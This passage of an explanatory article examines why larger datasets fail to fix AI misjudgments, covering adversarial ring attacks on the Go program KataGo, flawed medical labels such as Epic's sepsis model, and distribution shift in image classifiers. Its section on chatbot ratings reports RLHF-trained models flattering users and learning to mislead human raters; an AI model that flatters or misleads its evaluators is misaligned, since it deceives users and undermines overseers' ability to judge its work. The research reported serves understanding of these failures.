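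Large storms outside the tropics didn't help the model, though some had equally low air pressure. Very low pressure is closely linked to strong winds in the tropics, but much less so elsewhere. Sun and colleagues think this difference is why the model couldn't apply what it had learned from those storms. As with loss of smell, the relation between signs and outcome changed.

The experiment also suggests why AI models can do well on many local heat records. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on global data has examples from both cities. But Sun and colleagues tested an older model that gives single forecasts, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the newer ensembles.

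### A ring of stones

A program that plays a board game can generate as many training games as its developers have the computing power for, while a weather model can learn only from storms that have happened. The rules also determine who won, which makes that label more reliable than a doctor's diagnosis or a weather reconstruction. If lots of data and reliable labels were enough for good judgment, these programs should have few serious weaknesses.

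In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones don't move once placed. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and a player removes an opponent's whole group by filling the last empty point touching it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned from tens of millions of games against itself. Someone who played three games a day for fifty years would play about 55,000. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search ranked highest and who won.

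In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't look at its weights.

The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo used. This worked when KataGo didn't search ahead, but a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected version, which found a more interesting weakness.

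The winning plan works roughly like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures all of it at once.

The Go program KataGo lost games in which it surrounded its opponent's stones with a ring of its own but failed to detect that the opponent was surrounding the ring. A human player can see the danger and either rescue the ring or capture the stones inside it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

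KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Even amateurs can beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

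People can also use the plan without a computer's help. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used similar attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

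### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. This soon worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

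Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after more training and tried two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defense | Visits per move | Games lost to a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
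| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat that adversary. After each round, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had faced if it searched a little, but it remained vulnerable to the next one. The adversaries changed the ring's size and position or the stones inside it, differences that barely matter to a human defender.

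The last defense tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top humans but was also vulnerable to rings, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

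The researchers also found a new attack that doesn't use rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defenses gave some protection. After the nine rounds, another newly trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They suggest finding attacks faster and training against a varied population of opponents. No later study seems to have reported a complete fix.

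### Why more games against itself didn't help

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. A program that trains against itself meets only opponents that play the way it does. If neither side tries to capture rings, the games contain few examples of a captured ring, so training does little to change how the program plays.

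Simply playing more games would do little to correct this. Suppose one training position in a million contains a doomed ring, and the network gives the right result a probability of 1 percent. Its loss on that position is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, but the position adds only 0.0000046 to the average loss. A hundred times more games would include a hundred times more such positions, but their share of the average would stay the same. KataGo's developer increased that share by starting some games from ring positions.

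The labels can also be misleading. The winner of a finished game is certain, but the network learns to judge earlier positions from that result. If KataGo has a doomed ring and its opponent, another copy of KataGo, doesn't notice, the side with the ring may go on to win, and the doomed position is then labeled as a winning one. Labels in Go are therefore free of careless labeling and disagreements between experts, but they can still reflect a mistake that both players share.

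The repairs suggest that missing examples aren't the only problem. KataGo eventually trained on many ring positions and still failed on new variations. It seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of rings rather than the general idea that a ring can be surrounded and captured like any other group, which people can explain to a beginner quite easily.

### Is an attack a fair test?

One reply is that KataGo doesn't ordinarily face opponents who search for its weaknesses. It came out in 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Someone who wants advice on a normal game still has good reason to trust KataGo over any human. Likewise, patients don't choose their symptoms to fool a diagnostic system.

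This is a good reason not to treat the adversary's 97 percent win rate as KataGo's failure rate in ordinary games. If one ordinary game in a million reached a ring position and KataGo lost all of those games, the weakness would account for one loss per million games. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can aim for a ring position in every game.

How much the weakness matters therefore depends on who or what selects the cases. People who commit fraud or try to get past a security system look for inputs that the AI will misjudge, and they can reuse any they find. Even without an opponent, rare cases may become common as conditions change. Heat records over land, for example, are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, according to research cited by Van Velthoven and colleagues.

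## What happens when the answers a model learned from are wrong?

Unlike the winner of a game of Go, most medical labels depend on what somebody noticed, wrote down or billed for. People may make random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong box, or systematic ones, such as overlooking the same type of tumor every time. A label may also be a proxy, which accurately records something other than what the developers want to know, such as medical spending instead of severity of illness.

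### Which errors more data can wash out

Suppose a million X-rays are each labeled "pneumonia" or "healthy", and a careless clerk flips 10 percent of the labels at random. Among X-rays that clearly show pneumonia, about nine in ten still have the right label. A model trained with the usual loss does best by giving these X-rays a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, matching the share with that label. Because 0.9 is above one half, the model still correctly answers "pneumonia".

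With only a few examples, most of the labels could be wrong by chance. For three similar X-rays, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. For eleven, it is about 0.03 percent, so more data does help.

Now suppose the clerk labels every case of one unusual type of pneumonia "healthy". A simple way to estimate a probability from a limited number of cases is to add one imaginary case with each label. If all *n* real cases have the label "healthy", the estimated probability of pneumonia is 1/(*n* + 2):

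| Cases of this type, all labeled "healthy" | Estimated probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 98 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.1% |

All of these patients have pneumonia, so more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, when the label is a proxy, more examples help the model predict the proxy but don't make the proxy a better measure of what it stands for.

Random mistakes still do some harm. If the true probability of pneumonia for some kind of X-ray is *p*, the share labeled "pneumonia" is:

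0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

A patient with a 2 percent risk would therefore get an estimate of about 12 percent. The patients stay in the right order, because the estimate rises whenever *p* does, but the differences between their estimates shrink to 80 percent of their true size. A model needs roughly 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many examples to detect these smaller differences equally well. Developers who know how often the labels are flipped can reverse the formula to recover the true probabilities.

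### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters (hospital visits or stays). A doctor would have to take on 37 new patients every day for thirty years to match that.

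Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied training data. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, despite raising an alert in 18 percent of all hospitalizations.

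The model did catch 183 patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. Early treatment might have saved some of their lives, but the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts to find each one.

Michigan's result was not unusually bad. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, one covering nine hospitals, and found an overall AUC of 0.65.

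In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the labels the model learned from. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the time doctors intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

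Billing codes can miss many sepsis cases, especially the less obvious ones. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* found that hospitals had correctly coded only 30.7 percent of severe cases in the records it examined. If the patient's chart didn't mention sepsis by name, the probability of correct coding was 5.5 percent. Hospitals were more likely to code the sickest patients correctly. These weren't Epic's training records, but a model trained on labels like these would learn to classify the less obvious cases as not sepsis.

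The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) or a test for lactate, which rises when organs lack oxygen. If the model raises a patient's score after such an order, the score may look accurate but give the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They measured the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores:

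| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Before these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

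But copying the doctors explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the lack of early information may account for more than half of Epic's decline.

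The study also covered only one medical center. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. The model could do this even if its predictions add little to what doctors already know, since a reminder could lead a busy team to act on a suspicion sooner.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment.

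The new version did better than the original everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only the scores given before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients it caught in time, it typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors' first relevant order, depending on the health system.

False alarms remained common. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis patients, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

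The labels in this test also depended on doctors' decisions. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis was counted as not having it. The study therefore can't show whether the new version finds cases that doctors miss completely. An alert could also lead doctors to order the tests and drugs that make a patient count as having sepsis, though Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change when hospitals switched versions.

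Even a standard definition can put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patients met the definition that many sepsis models learn from. A model that perfectly predicted when patients would meet that definition might still issue its alert after a good doctor would have acted.

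In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### When spending stands in for illness

A label can be accurate and still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. American health systems use prediction tools to choose patients for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label it learned to predict was the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

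This choice made some sense because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programs were partly meant to save money. The tool also predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

But at the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the score where the health system automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score, so the difference wasn't just in how many diagnoses doctors had recorded.

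The cause was a gap between the care patients needed and the care they received. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Leaving race out of the tool's inputs couldn't correct a label that already reflected these differences.

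More patient records would have made the cost predictions more accurate without removing the bias. Changing the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in a year.

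The chronic-conditions model used a better label for health but was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model's. A company that judged the two models only by how well they predicted costs would have chosen the cost model.

The tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84 percent.

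### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

Few hospitals can afford to have radiologists label 100,000 X-rays for research, so developers often run a program that searches existing radiology reports for disease names and for phrases that rule those diseases out. The NIH used this method to label the chest X-rays in several of the shortcut studies.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label in the NIH collection. He accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the condition. Even by this lenient standard, only 60 percent of the "pneumonia" labels and 70 percent of the "enlarged heart" labels were right.

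The worst label was "emphysema", which usually means a lung disease that destroys the air sacs. In 86 percent of the images with this label, the patient instead had subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The labeling program apparently didn't distinguish the two meanings. A model trained on these labels would mostly learn to find air under the skin, and adding a million more reports labeled by the same program wouldn't help.

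A test set from the same collection would contain the same mistake, so a model that learned to find air under the skin would score higher than one that correctly identified the lung disease.

Better text-reading programs could fix the confusion over emphysema, but the reports are also incomplete. A radiologist may write only "no change" if the patient had an X-ray the day before, or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the scan. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), people who looked at 650 images gave every one a label for fluid around the lungs. Two others worked from the written reports, and they gave that label in only 195 and 219 cases, respectively. If a program assumes that a finding is absent whenever the report doesn't mention it, it will label some patients with fluid as not having any.

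Two other large chest X-ray collections have similar problems. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from these collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60 percent of the labels.

These checks were small, and a reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove the label wrong. The radiologist who wrote the original report may have known the patient's history and seen a sharper image. But that wouldn't explain the emphysema labels, where the mistake has an obvious cause.

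Having radiologists record labels directly can work better, but it doesn't prevent systematic mistakes. Oakden-Rayner also checked a Stanford collection of arm and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal while reading them. The radiologists marked 92 percent of the images with fractures as abnormal, but only 60 percent of those with worn joints.

### Mistakes in standard test sets

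Developers compare models on public test sets and usually assume the labels are correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten popular test sets of images, text or sound. They used models to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

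On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 test images (about 6 percent). The true share may be closer to 20 percent, because a more careful review by experts also found errors among images the model hadn't flagged. Many of those images showed more than one of the listed objects, so their labels were incomplete rather than plainly false.

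Most of the mistakes were systematic. People are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, for example, and a model can learn this pattern. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on only the test images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. The large model NASNet ranked first when scored against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first.

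This suggests that larger models are better at reproducing people's mistakes, but the comparison may be unfair to some of them. The researchers used ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to flag suspicious ImageNet labels and propose alternatives. An image entered this group only if the workers preferred ResNet-50's suggestion, which probably helped models that make similar predictions. Northcutt and colleagues found the same trend in another image collection, but they used a similar method there. They also couldn't tell whether the larger models had learned the mistakes in training or developers had tuned them to fit the test labels.

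The mistakes hardly affected the overall rankings, because most ImageNet labels are right. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would score higher than ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of images that were mislabeled and had a clear correction rose from about 3 to 9 percent. If the chest X-ray labels are as bad as the radiologists' checks suggest, developers who trust them could easily choose the wrong model.

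### The ceiling set by imitating experts

A model trained on experts' labels can do better than the experts, except on the mistakes they share. Suppose five radiologists label each X-ray, and each makes random, independent mistakes on 10 percent of them. The majority will be wrong on only 0.9 percent, so a model that learned to match the majority would make fewer mistakes than any of the five. But if another 4 percent of X-rays show a disease in a form that all five mistake for healthy tissue, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

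The test can also hide any improvement. If the same radiologists label the test set, a model that recognizes the disease in those 4 percent of images will lose points for it. Only an independent label, such as a biopsy result, can show whether the model or the radiologists are right.

A knee X-ray model published in 2021 shows how much researchers can learn by training on a different label. Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade misses.

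The developers trained their model to predict how much pain patients reported, using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 other people. If they had trained it to reproduce radiologists' grades instead, it would probably have missed the same things the radiologists did.

On a standard pain scale, the gap between Black and other patients was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9 percent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's prediction reduced it by 43 percent, to 6.1. This suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a visible cause in the knee that the standard grade misses.

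A knee X-ray can reveal which clinic a patient attended, and perhaps their race, so the model might have predicted pain from these instead. The developers found no sign that it relied on clues specific to one clinic. Among patients of the same race, it also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, which it couldn't have done by recognizing race alone.

The choice of training patients also mattered. When the developers removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much when they trained it on mixed groups of the same size.

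Reported pain is still an imperfect label for knee damage, because mood, sleep and other illnesses can also affect how much pain a patient reports. The model's predictions accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grade. The developers couldn't say which features of the knee the model used, and they didn't test whether patients would do better if doctors used its predictions to decide whether to operate.

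### Ratings that train chatbots

Chatbots also learn from people's judgments. After a language model has learned from text, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the chatbot so its answers score higher. The label is the rater's preference, a proxy for which answer is more accurate or helpful.

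In the usual formula, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Suppose raters choose a flattering but wrong answer over a blunt but correct one 60 percent of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. A million more ratings from similar people would only make the estimate of this difference more precise. More ratings would have helped if the raters had usually preferred the correct answer and made only occasional random mistakes.

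OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

Experiments suggest that flattery earns better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. People rated responses higher in quality when the model took their side, and were more willing to use that model again. But these models also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These conflicts have no answer key, so the experiments show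 a preference for agreement more clearly than a preference for false answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested correctness directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is this kind of training. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers weren't correct more often, and people accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. The models were small and old by current standards, and raters with more time or better tools might have caught more of the mistakes.

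## Have larger models and datasets removed these failures?

Many of the failures described so far occurred in older, smaller models, so later models may not have them. The longest record of what happens as models grow comes from research on ordinary photographs, in which hundreds of models have been compared on familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

### Two test scores on one plot

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models that name the object in a photograph. Most were trained on the standard ImageNet training set of about 1.2 million images. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet's test set with its accuracy on new sets of photographs. Some of the same researchers had built one of these sets, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could.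 Another, ObjectNet, shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds.

All 78 models with ordinary training were less accurate on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 than on the familiar test set, although people do about equally well on both. But on a plot of accuracy on the new set against accuracy on the familiar one, the models fell almost exactly on a single line, so a model's score on the familiar set was enough to predict its score on the new one.

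The line is straight only if the axes show the odds of a right answer on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the change of test set halves a model's odds of being right:

| Accuracy on familiar cases | Odds | Odds after the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |

Better models score higher on both familiar and new cases, and the gap between the two scores shrinks. Suppose an expert gets 90 percent right on both sets. A model that gets 92 percent right on the familiar cases would beat the expert there but score only 85 percent on the new ones. To match the expert on the new cases, it would need to score about 94.7 percent on the familiar ones. If an error floor capped its familiar score at 94 percent, more data of the same kind would never be enough for it to match the expert on the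 new cases.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for satellite images from later years and for wildlife photographs from new cameras. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, including some built with much older methods. When they trained models on random samples of between 1 and 80 percent of a collection of small images, larger samples raised scores on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The models stayed on the same line, however, so their scores on unfamiliar images rose only as much as the improvement on familiar ones would predict.

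### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call a model's distance above the line its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

In their example, model A scores 80 percent on the familiar set and 75 percent on the new one, while model B scores 90 and 76 percent. If the line halves the odds, it predicts 67 percent for A and 82 percent for B on the new set, so A's effective robustness is about +8 points and B's about −6. Someone who needed a model for the new cases should still choose B, which gets slightly more of them right. Effective robustness is instead useful for finding out whether a change in training did anything beyond making the model more accurate in general.

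The study included 86 models that used techniques meant to make them more robust, but these techniques gave little or no benefit on new photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of shift, and it didn't help reliably. Some models pretrained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while another model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

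The most accurate of the models with extra data lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 that the line predicted. Taori and colleagues concluded in 2020 that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap. A much more robust type of model appeared the following year.

### Where the line breaks

This close relation may not hold in medicine. Miller and colleagues also trained models to recognize tumors in microscope images of tissue, then tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, and randomly altering the training images only reduced it.

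Models that score better on familiar data can even do worse than lower-scoring ones after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with input features irrelevant to the answer can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can cause it too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simple type of model that relying on a shortcut can improve performance on familiar data, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on familiar cases may be choosing the one that relies most on the shortcut.

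Something like this happened with the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues, which did worse in Indiana as their scores at familiar hospitals rose.

### Why CLIP did better

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of from images labeled with a fixed list of categories. It learned to match each image with its own caption rather than another image's. To classify a new photograph, it compares the image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match.

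Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only 6. It also did much better on sketches and ObjectNet than the trend line for earlier models predicted. The larger training set may explain this, but CLIP also differed from earlier models in several other ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes: the number of images, the variety of images, the captions used in training, the descriptions used in testing, and the procedure for matching images with text.

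To test whether learning from captions makes a model more robust, the researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match these images with their text and another to predict the images' category labels. For a given accuracy on standard test images, both models had roughly the same accuracy on different kinds of images, so learning from text had added no effective robustness.

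They then trained a CLIP model on a more varied collection of almost 15 million Flickr images. It was 37.9 percent accurate on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 percent on the shifted test sets. For comparison, they built a model that first learned from the images alone, then learned categories from the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions contained exactly one category name. This model scored 35.7 and 18.8 percent, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's. Both were more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy, though they were trained on far fewer than 400 million images.

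Changing the descriptions used in testing made no real difference, and neither did applying similar matching procedures to ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied images. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use varied web images without paying people to label them.

The evidence that variety matters is stronger than the evidence that the number of images doesn't. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as an explanation because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that smaller random samples left effective robustness unchanged. But those samples came from collections no larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggested that size might start to matter only once a dataset is large enough for accuracy on familiar images to level off. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023)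 still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question and cited evidence that models can be as robust as people if they have enough data.

Variety alone is not enough either. The models trained on Flickr images were robust for models of their accuracy, but they got most of the ImageNet photographs wrong, while a standard ImageNet model gets about 77 percent right. A web collection tends to become more varied as it grows, but a collection of X-rays from one hospital gains much less variety from another year of patients.

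CLIP can also lose robustness when developers adapt it. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that effective robustness dropped significantly after researchers trained a new final layer on ImageNet, even though they left the rest of CLIP's image network unchanged. A hospital that adapts a broadly trained model to its own scans therefore can't assume the adapted model is as robust as the original.

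### CLIP's own shortcuts

Varied data also contains misleading patterns. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on pictures that combine birds with different backgrounds. CLIP recognized 88 percent of waterbirds against water, but only 70 percent against land. The researchers' own model depended less on the background, though it had learned from 12 million images and CLIP from 400 million.

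In 2024, another group made a harder test called CounterAnimals, which uses real photographs instead of composites. It shows the same kinds of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model tested was more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the photographs with unusual surroundings.

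The background may not be the main reason for the gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) separated the animals from their backgrounds, and for some models the gap hardly changed. It stayed at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. The paper attributes many of the errors to unusual viewpoints, variation in how large the animal appears, and confusion between similar species. If that is right, part of what looked like a shortcut is ordinary distribution shift, though CLIP still has trouble with unfamiliar pictures. Adding polar bears on grass to the training data would then help less than the test suggested.

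Larger versions of CLIP seem to be less easily misled. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which CLIP connected an image with the wrong category. Causes included misleading visual cues, words with two meanings, such as "crane", and text in the image. The larger versions were consistently better at telling real examples of a category from misleading ones.

Different models tend to lose accuracy in the same categories when the usual cues are missing. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models on images with and without the cues that usually accompany each category. For a typical pair of models, the differences in accuracy between the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.69 across categories. Replacing one model with another may therefore do little to help in the categories where models rely most on these cues.

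### When a larger model relies more on a shortcut

A larger model can also do worse on unusual cases while doing better on average. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in models much larger than needed to fit every training example. They attribute this to training favoring solutions that require memorizing fewer examples.

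Suppose a collection contains 2,000 photographs of birds. The background matches the type of bird in 1,900 of them and is misleading in the other 100. The bird's shape is the real sign, but it is unclear in 200 photographs. A very large model can fit everything in two ways:

- It can rely on shape and memorize the 200 photographs where the shape is unclear.
- It can rely on the background and memorize the 100 photographs where the background is misleading.

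Relying on the background leaves less to memorize, so training favors it. The model will then do well on most new photographs but badly on those of birds in unusual places, because memorizing the old exceptions doesn't help with new ones. With a hundred times more photographs in the same proportions, relying on the background would mean memorizing 10,000 photographs instead of 20,000. Training would still favor the background, unless the model was no longer large enough to memorize so many.

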